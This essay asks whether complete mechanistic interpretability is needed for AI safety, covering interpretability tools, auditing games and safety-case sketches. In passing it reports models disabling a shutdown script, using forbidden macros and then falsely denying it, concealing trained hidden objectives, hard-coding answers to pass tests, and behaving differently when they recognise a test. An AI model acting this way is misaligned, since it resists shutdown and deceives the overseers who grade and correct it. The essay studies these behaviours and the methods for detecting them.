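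Updating an explanation of a network could also be harder than updating a proof about software. When the seL4 team added a request that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week of one person's time. A much larger set of additions, including support for interrupts, took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify, about a third of the time the team had already spent on verification. Fine-tuning a network may change every weight at once, and it isn't clear how much of an old explanation would still be correct.

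### Reverse-engineering compiled programs

Verification starts with source code, but interpretability researchers are more like analysts who have only a compiled program. These analysts rarely try to explain the whole program. *Top-Level Goals in Reverse Engineering Executable Software* lists reasons for their work, including finding security weaknesses, investigating malicious software and connecting new software to old programs that exist only in compiled form.

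Analysts typically get an overview of the program, scan the parts that seem relevant, and then run experiments to test specific hypotheses. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a photo editor secretly uploads pictures. On an ordinary computer, the editor has to send data through system calls to the operating system. The analyst can look for these calls, trace which data reach them, and run the editor with a test picture. The analyst doesn't need to understand how the editor sharpens or rotates photos.

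This can even support a universal claim. If the editor has no way to request a network connection and can't load new code or start other programs, it can't upload pictures by the usual route, whatever the rest of its code does. There is no such shortcut for ruling out deception in a language model, because both honest and deceptive answers come out as text. Software analysts can also rely on the processor's documentation and on common programming and compiler patterns, whereas researchers are still working out what the basic units of a network are.

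### A microprocessor with every connection visible

Even complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run video games, and Jonas and Kording could record or disable any transistor while the simulated processor started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

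Engineers already understand this processor. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and activates the components that carry it out, for example by adding two numbers. Those components are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the neuroscience methods would lead towards this explanation.

They first disabled one transistor at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, and disabling any of 1,560 others kept all three from starting. The remaining transistors mattered for only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that a particular game happens to need, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

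Next, they compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors correlated strongly, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Labeling them by this correlation would have been misleading, much like labeling a dictionary entry only by the texts that activate it.

Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some matched real signals, including the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These findings were correct, but they didn't explain how the processor carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods revealed interesting structure but fell well short of a satisfying understanding.

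The experiment covered only the start of three games, and Jonas and Kording accept that tasks isolating a single operation could have made the results more informative. Interpretability researchers also have methods that the study did not test. Still, it is good evidence that a perfect wiring diagram and unlimited recordings are not enough to understand a system. Jonas and Kording already knew how the processor worked, so they could see that their methods had failed, but nobody has similar knowledge of a large language model.

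### How many person-years?

A rough estimate of the labour starts with the number of items to study. Suppose a person works 2,000 hours a year and needs ten minutes to read examples for one item and label it.

| Items to label | Number | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 | 1,056 | 0.1 |
| Live pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition | about 10,000 | 0.8 |
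| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 26 |
| Entries in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary | 34 million | 2,800 |
| Features in a hypothetical larger catalogue | 1 billion | 83,000 |

At $200,000 per person-year, the last two would cost about $570 million and $17 billion. Excluding the dead entries in the Claude dictionary would reduce its total to about 1,000 person-years. But that dictionary covers only one layer and probably misses most of the features in that layer. The estimate also leaves out the computing power needed to find the rest.

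Ten minutes might be enough to label a dictionary entry, but proofs take much longer. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years verifying about 7,500 lines of C, or roughly three hours per line. CompCert took about one hour per line of the compiler itself. If each dictionary entry needed as much work as a line of verified code, the totals would be far higher.

| Time per entry | 34 million entries | 1 billion entries |
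|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, for a label | 2,800 person-years | 83,000 person-years |
| 1 hour, as for CompCert | 17,000 person-years | 500,000 person-years |
| 3 hours, as for seL4 | 50,000 person-years | 1.5 million person-years |

Klein and colleagues also mention an industry rule of thumb of about $10,000 per line of code for a demanding security certificate. At that price, certifying 34 million entries would cost $340 billion. A dictionary entry isn't equivalent to a line of code, so these figures mainly show how much the total cost depends on the standard of evidence.

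None of these totals includes interactions between features. Spending one minute on each of the 99 million virtual weights that remained in Turner and colleagues' one-layer transformer would take about 800 person-years.

Regularities could reduce the work considerably. The 200,000 features in the earlier example of tokens in different languages would take 17 person-years to label separately, but a single rule could describe them all. Olah also hopes that many features are universal, meaning that they recur in different models, so researchers could reuse what they learn from one model when studying the next. If most features aren't universal, researchers may have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stop changing every year. There is good evidence that some features recur in image classifiers, but the Clock and Pizza networks show that even models trained on the same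 task can use different algorithms.

### What automation makes cheap

Language models can write labels at a tiny fraction of the cost of human labour. If a model processes 5,000 tokens per entry at $1 per million tokens, labelling 34 million entries would cost $170,000, and labelling a billion would cost $5 million. Labour is therefore no longer the main obstacle to labelling every entry, but the labels may not be accurate enough, since GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL were mostly poor.

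Better models may write better labels, but showing that none of them is wrong would still take a lot of work. Suppose people check 1,000 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. At ten minutes per label, this takes about a month of one person's working time. They can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows about 100,000 wrong labels among 34 million. To rule out even one wrong label with the same confidence, they would have to check about 95% of the labels.

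Automation can also help with experiments, as in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's tests of machine-written rules. Interpretability agents go further by using a language model to choose experiments, run them and revise the explanation based on the results. This could catch labels that fit a feature's inputs but not its effects. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of six main approaches in the field, and discuss guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

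Some steps remain difficult even if labels and experiments become easy to produce. An agent that explains every entry in a dictionary hasn't shown that the dictionary is complete. More experiments don't prove that a claim holds on every input, and in the worst case this is hard to prove for AI systems as well as for people. People still have to decide what counts as deception and whether a formal definition captures what they mean.

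### Can people trust an automated auditor?

Olah compares automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Computers have proved the theorem, but people can't follow the whole proof. Olah admits that part of his discomfort with both is aesthetic. His more serious worry is whether people should trust one AI system to check another for safety.

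Using several AI auditors may help less than it seems, because auditors trained on similar data may miss the same features. Suppose two auditors each miss one harmful feature in ten. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in 100. If they miss the same features, together they still miss one in ten.

Software verification suggests a partial answer. CompCert's developers don't have to trust the code that assigns variables to storage locations, because a checker that has been proved correct examines its results. Similarly, Monniaux and Boulmé explain that the proof assistant used for CompCert lets any tool construct a proof, because a small core program checks the result. People could therefore have good reason to believe a proof written by an AI system, even if nobody fully understood it.

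People already trust some very long proofs because a program checks them, and people need to understand only the statement of the theorem. According to Trustworthy Systems, the machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem takes about 60,000 lines, less than a third of the length of the seL4 proof. A label such as "responds to legal terms" is harder to check this way because it has no exact meaning that a program could test.

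The checker can also have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in CompCert's proof assistant, but consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit one by accident. This is less reassuring if the proof comes from an AI system that might be trying to mislead people. Rechecking the proof with a separate, simple program would reduce the risk, and seL4's proof assistant makes this possible.

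Olah sees a possible middle ground in which AI speeds up the research but people verify the important parts. For seL4, one of those parts is the abstract specification, about 4,900 lines long. At ten minutes per line, one person could read it in about five months. A catalogue of a billion features is far too long for people to check this way, so they would need a much shorter statement of what makes the model safe and a proof that a program could check.

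## Does assuring safety require complete understanding?

Complete understanding is necessary if nobody could assure a model's safety without it, and sufficient if it would assure safety on its own. Supporters of enumerative safety need good reasons to believe it is both before the effort is justified. Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as one of the field's open problems.

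### Does a guarantee need every part?

The argument for requiring complete understanding is that a single unexamined part of the model can make a universal claim false, as feature G did in the seven-feature network. Nobody can know that a part is irrelevant without examining it.

This is right, but researchers can examine a part without understanding it. Suppose a model does something harmful only if a certain score exceeds 1. Researchers understand the main features that feed into the score and prove that these never add up to more than 0.6. Another 30 units feed into it, and nobody knows what they represent. If each unit's output is between 0 and 1 and its weight is at most 0.01, the 30 units can add at most 0.3, so the score never exceeds 0.9, whatever they represent.

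The trick works only if the unexplained part is small. With 3,000 such units, the limit would be 30, and the proof would fail even if the units almost never fired together. The same looseness spoiled the compact proofs for larger networks.

A reader of Nanda's 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested changing the model instead. If researchers understand 99.9% of it, they can run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit. This would work in the seven-feature network, since the proof is correct once G is removed. But someone replied that in a real model, the "understood" part may still contain things nobody understands, for example in the exact values of an SAE's coefficients or in entries whose labels are slightly wrong. The change would also hurt performance, since GPT-4 performed much worse when researchers replaced just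 one layer with its dictionary's reconstruction.

So a guarantee doesn't strictly require complete understanding. But the known alternatives require either tight limits on what the unexplained parts can do or a willingness to do without those parts, and neither is available for today's large models.

### The ambitious case

Researchers who want to understand networks fully don't necessarily want a guarantee. Supporters of ambitious interpretability, including a researcher behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, accept that full understanding may be impossible but think it is worth attempting.

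One of their reasons is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each run gives only a few clues, and they can mislead. A debugger, which shows what the program is doing as it runs, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Mechanistic understanding could similarly distinguish between explanations that are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone, such as whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to.

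The other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, while those who found it by trial and error may get no warning.

Supporters also claim that they can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually tighten them. In 2022, the explanation of how a model completes sentences like the one about Alice and Bob involved more than two dozen attention heads, the separate units within an attention module. These heads had over 1,500 channels in total, 64 each, and the explanation left out the MLPs. Weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is somewhat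 unfair, because researchers trained the newer models to be easy to read. Supporters hope to build a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, and use what they learn from it to build the next one.

Critics ask what "full understanding" would mean. No person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and a summary short enough to remember would lose unusual cases, as Hendrycks and Hiscott warned in AI Frontiers. A more modest aim is for a person to be able to answer any one question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to examine the whole model to rule out hidden structure that could change it. If good evidence is enough without certainty, it isn't clear how the ambitious project differs from the pragmatic one.

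This seems a fair objection to the word "full". It weakens the two reasons less, since a debugger is useful even if it doesn't show everything.

### The pragmatic case

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. The reasoning was that a deceptive AI could easily fake its answers but not its internal processes. He now thinks people who make this argument apply a double standard, because they see the flaws in testing a model's behaviour but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. The tools miss things, nobody has the right answers to check their results against, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there isn't any. He asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model.

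He expects that, without a breakthrough, neither kind of method will provide high reliability for AI far more capable than people. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research. In the meantime he wants several imperfect layers of defence, including interpretability. A layer can help even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

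One reader thought he was too generous to behavioural methods. Companies put far more effort into training a chatbot to sound friendly than into shaping what happens inside it, so a commercial model's activations may be a more faithful guide than its words.

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Dictionaries still left substantial errors, and models often compensated when researchers removed a part. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Those models now showed behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising safety tests, so researchers could study it directly.

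The team now starts from a goal that would matter for advanced AI, picks a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it (a "proxy task"), and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing activations on just one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda said in his talk on the pivot that the field's efforts towards near-complete understanding had been useless here.

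In another example, researchers did not need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

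These are good examples of partial understanding answering a real question, but they don't provide assurance. The correction to Sonnet 4.5 was only partial, so the true rate could be higher than 8%, and the team observed Gemini's compliance only on the prompts it tried. Google DeepMind doesn't claim otherwise. It describes complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and says only that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

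Some critics of the pivot object to planning research around expected benefits at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what people would do with their theories. Others reply that most progress comes in small steps, and that these can reduce risk substantially.

### Drugs and aircraft

People already trust many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still can't fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Regulators approve medicines mainly because trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Complete understanding may not be necessary for AI either.

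Part of the answer is that nobody claims a drug never causes harm. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, and doctors can watch for it after the trial. That standard is sensible when a bad reaction harms one patient and the regulator can withdraw the drug, but it is less reassuring when one failure could be catastrophic or the same input triggers the same failure in every copy of a model.

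Drug trials also depend on the drug acting the same way after the trial. That is harder to assume of a model that can detect when it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 often could. Some users also search for prompts that make a model misbehave, whereas patients don't search for foods that make their medicine toxic.

Aircraft are a different case, because engineers understand a great deal about them. Aviation regulators expect each kind of catastrophic failure in a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with test flights alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers calculate it instead. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, the rate is

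1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so engineers have to look for anything that could break all three systems at once, such as a shared power supply. They don't need to know everything about the aircraft, but they need to know how its parts can fail together. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes a similar point by comparing people who see no need for scientific theories of AI to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear.

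The comparison therefore shows that complete understanding isn't a general requirement for trust. For AI, it supports a claim that failures are rare, based on tests and enough theory to explain why those tests are representative. Most of that theory is missing for large language models.

### Using structure that nobody reads

ARC takes a position between the two camps. It wants to use all the structure in a model, but it doesn't require a person to understand that structure. Ideally, an algorithm would produce the mechanistic estimates. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

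This removes the need for people to understand every entry in the list. They would have to understand the algorithm and agree on what it should estimate, but they could leave a billion features unlabelled. A better estimate of rare outputs would also be useful long before anyone can estimate everything.

Finding the structure is still difficult. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much time partially understanding enormous models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Its own explanation of the 432-parameter network is still incomplete. The result would also be an estimate, not a proof.

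### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, as a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

Neither statement requires a complete list. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them. Detecting "most" problems is a much weaker aim than showing that there are none.

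Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

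Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, written from outside the field, describes the same shift across it, with researchers giving up on a single technique that would explain everything and starting over.

It is too early to call Amodei's goal a failure, and interpretability now plays a part in investigating real incidents, which it didn't when he set the goal. But "reliably" and "most" set a high standard, and the goal still looks some way off. Lie detectors that work well on prompted lies still miss many lies that come from training, and Lindsey considers it urgent to improve and evaluate methods that monitor activations.

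### Does the metric replace the understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that the pragmatic approach combines two aims that don't fit together. Researchers put extra effort into studying a model's internals, but then have to beat simpler methods that don't use them. Projects continue if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Over time, the author fears, "the metric moved" becomes the only kind of progress that counts.

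The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe things that aren't in the activation. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* adds that an autoencoder trained on an unsuitable layer missed a flaw researchers had deliberately put into the model. Researchers can still use such a tool to find ideas to check with other experiments, but it would be a poor basis for saying that a model has no hidden aims.

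Google DeepMind recognises the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". If 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark came with such an admission, the detector would score 90%, but it would catch none of the lies told by a model that never makes these admissions.

In the work on Sonnet 4.5, for example, subtracting several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't bring out the misbehaviour. A team that had optimised for removing those mentions would have stopped too early, and one that had optimised for more misbehaviour could have produced it artificially. The Anthropic researchers prefer to explore freely and use objective tasks mainly as a final check.

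Proxy tasks can also measure understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. In others, they use an explanation to predict what changing the prompt will do. Researchers can therefore avoid the trap, but only if they keep asking what their metric would miss. Amodei advises developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam and be very hesitant to train a model on the results. A model trained on them may learn to pass the exam while keeping the problem.

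### What a complete description leaves open

Now suppose researchers succeed and can explain everything a model does. Call the model f, so that f(x) is its output on input x. Let W(s, f(x)) be what happens when the model produces that output in situation s, and let H be 1 if the result is harmful and 0 if it isn't. To show that the model never causes harm, they would have to show that

H(W(s, f(x))) = 0

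for every input and every situation in which people might use it. Complete reverse engineering explains f. It doesn't supply W or H.

W is a forecast of how the world responds. Imagine a model that tells every farmer who asks that soybeans will be the most profitable crop. If only one farmer follows the advice, she earns more, but if every farmer does, the price collapses and they all lose money. The model's mechanisms are identical in both cases, so studying them would not reveal how many farmers follow the advice.

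H is a definition of harm. If a user asks a chatbot what his friends are doing on Saturday, and it conceals the surprise party they are throwing for him, the chatbot has deliberately misled him. A complete explanation would show how and why it did so, but people would still have to decide whether this is the kind of deception they wanted to rule out.

Developers can avoid the forecast by making claims about the model itself, such as that it never deliberately deceives. They would still need the definition, and the claim would cover fewer harms, since an honest model can give disastrous advice by mistake. Even with the definition and full knowledge of the mechanisms, checking that a claim holds for every input can be computationally hard.

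Amodei raises a more practical version of the problem. He supposes that researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, and asks, "So what?" In his medical analogy, a doctor uses a scan to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and scans the patient again to see whether it worked. A perfect scanner would make the diagnosis much better, but somebody would still have to find a treatment.

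## Which safety claims can partial understanding support?

Partial understanding of a network can still be useful, depending on what someone wants to claim. It can show that something is present but not that it is absent, just as a scan of one lung can reveal a tumour but can't show that the patient has none. The table orders six kinds of claim by how much they have to cover.

| Claim | What it has to cover | Evidence needed | Example |
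|---|---|---|---|
| This representation exists | One feature | The label fits the feature's activity, and changing the feature has the expected effect | Chat models have a direction for refusal |
| This mechanism caused this output | The main path to one output | Changing the mechanism changes the output as predicted | Claude answers "Sacramento" when researchers replace its Texas features with California ones |
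| Training changed this mechanism | One mechanism, before and after training | A comparison of the two versions, and ideally a model trained without the suspected data | Faulty data apparently led a Claude model to answer English prompts in Russian |
| This signal detects a behaviour at a measured error rate | Cases like those that matter | Tests on labelled examples that nobody used to build the detector | A probe catches 73% of prompted lies with about 1% false alarms |
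| This behaviour is rarer than a stated bound | The whole distribution of inputs | A representative sample, or a reliable estimate from the weights | Fewer than 3 conversations in a million contain deception |
| This behaviour never occurs | Every part that could cause it, on every input | A proof | The six-feature network states nothing false unless the user wants fiction |

As with the seven-feature network, an incomplete list can reveal a harmful path but can't rule one out. How likely researchers are to miss a harmful behaviour depends on how many traces it leaves. Suppose a dictionary contains each of a model's features with probability c, independently, and a behaviour involves k features, any of which would alert the researchers. The chance that the dictionary contains at least one of them is

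1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

A dictionary with only 10% of the features would reveal a behaviour that involves 20 features 88% of the time, but one that involves a single feature only 10% of the time. To have a 99% chance of noticing the behaviour, researchers would need about 21% of the features if it involves 20, and 99% if it involves one. Someone who claims that a behaviour never occurs has to account for the possibility that it involves only one feature. Real dictionaries also tend to miss the rarest features, which further lowers the chance of detection.

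### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game, an exercise in which auditors look for a problem that other researchers have trained into a model. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

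Three of the four human teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic later had AI agents play it, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. A different agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models. A person still had to review the transcripts.

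The interpretability tools and the data search were both important for winning the game, but their contributions are hard to separate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents could win with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. They worry that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents. Someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which documents to include in the SAE's training data.

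### Fifty-six models to audit

Results from one model may not carry over to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, once with example conversations and once with documents describing the behaviour. They then used two kinds of further training to make the models less likely to admit the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

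An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tool used another AI model to write varied texts for the target to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

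An SAE did help the agent audit a model that was biased against AI regulation, raising its success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but several other tools raised it to 14 or 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE showed relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A catalogue could therefore contain the right entry and still not lead an auditor to the right conclusion.

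The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose models were all trained the same way could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

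Despite these results, auditors may sometimes need internal evidence. In a different game from 2025, human teams with access only to models' outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that translates Claude's activations into readable text, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training aims to make the squared error

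‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible on average. The finished NLAs account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so a substantial part never makes it into the text.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

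The descriptions still contain many false statements. An NLA's description of a text about Korean history wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular historical source. Statements are more likely to be true when they concern a text's general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check a statement about the text by reading it, but they have no equivalent check for a statement about what the model is thinking. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

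Experiments can confirm some descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", an NLA described a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The result is good evidence that Claude represented the planned rhyme and used it, but little evidence about whether the NLA's other statements are accurate.

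NLAs also helped in the hidden-objective game. Without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The agents and scoring differed from those in the 2025 experiment, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. The NLA's training data also left out the invented documents, although the NLA started as a copy of a model that had learned from them. An SAE trained on generic data found features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

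This is an improvement, but an auditor who made one attempt would still miss the objective at least 85% of the time. NLAs also take too much compute to use everywhere. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, including the trigger for a backdoor.

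### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The examples Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe from these audits mostly support claims about particular outputs.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only when Claude wrote its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The evidence for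 the early calculation is stronger than the evidence against a plan, which rests partly on not having found one.

Another investigation looked at why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. The NLA showed that the model was already treating the user as, for example, a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

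In a more worrying case from the Mythos Preview system card, the model's instructions for a task prohibited macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. NLA descriptions contained reasoning about how to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's written output did not.

Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects it is in a test without saying so. The researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, the model suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, in 16% of trials that gave it the chance to take destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate on tests fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic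 and rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested.

These comparisons are good evidence that the NLA measures something related to awareness of tests, but the percentages don't reliably estimate how often Claude is aware. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than Claude stated it openly. Sampling may partly explain this. If 20 tokens in a 5,000-token answer reveal awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens misses all of them about 82% of the time.

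### How a safety case could use this evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models that might be capable of sabotage. One relies on interpretability, and all its evidence is hypothetical. Anthropic thinks probably nobody can give a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world. Ideally, a safety case would instead put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

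The interpretability sketch argues that the model can't carry out sabotage without triggering an alarm, and can't behave differently in tests without getting caught. It has five main steps:

1. Developers train dictionaries for every layer and identify entries related to sabotage, such as deception or an intention to carry out a harmful plan.
2. They monitor these entries while people use the model, and end the session if one of the most worrying entries activates.
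3. They change features related to truth to convince the model that it is either in a test or in unmonitored use, then check that it behaves the same way in both.
4. They test the method on three models with planted misalignment. The chosen entries have to activate whenever these models misbehave, and switching the entries off has to prevent the misbehaviour.
5. One team builds misaligned models, and another tries to catch them using the whole procedure.

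This argument requires dictionary entries to detect harmful reasoning reliably, and it uses planted examples to check that they do. It doesn't require a complete list of features, or even that the entries match the model's real units.

SAEs can still miss features, but Anthropic suggests a way to limit this problem. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training examples to learn a backdoor, and an SAE needs 100 examples of a feature to learn it. Training the SAE on somewhat more than 10% of the model's data should then be enough for it to learn the backdoor's features. But if the SAE needs 2,000 examples, even all the data might not be enough. Anthropic accepts that real measurements might show this approach to be impractical.

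The sketch depends on other unsettled assumptions. One is that some entries activate during harmful planning but rarely otherwise, yet an entry for harmful plans might also activate when the model writes about Voldemort. In a later Google DeepMind experiment, no single SAE entry could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which gives some reason to doubt that entries this specific exist. Whether a feature is dangerous may also depend on its circuit. The sketch requires that features keep their meanings during long conversations and that the model not notice when someone changes its beliefs about whether it is being tested. It also requires an AI system that is weak enough to trust but able to label even the subtlest features.

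The planted models also have to resemble models that become misaligned naturally, and the developers need a rule for when they have passed the final test. If the team trying to catch misaligned models fails once, improves its procedure and then succeeds in every later round, it isn't clear whether it has passed. Anthropic thinks none of its three sketches fully succeeds. It expects a real safety case to combine several approaches, including methods that limit the damage even if the model is malicious.

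Anthropic has since written a safety case for a real model, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes it as the first from a leading developer to address this kind of risk. The 60-page report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. It covers nine representative ways the model could cause catastrophic harm, so it too depends on whether the list leaves out anything important. Its evidence that Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company includes Anthropic's pre-deployment audits.

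### When a search finds nothing

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. For example, people may conclude that a model has no problem because an audit found none. How much a clean audit should reassure them depends on how often the audit would find a problem that was there. Researchers can measure this by planting problems on purpose.

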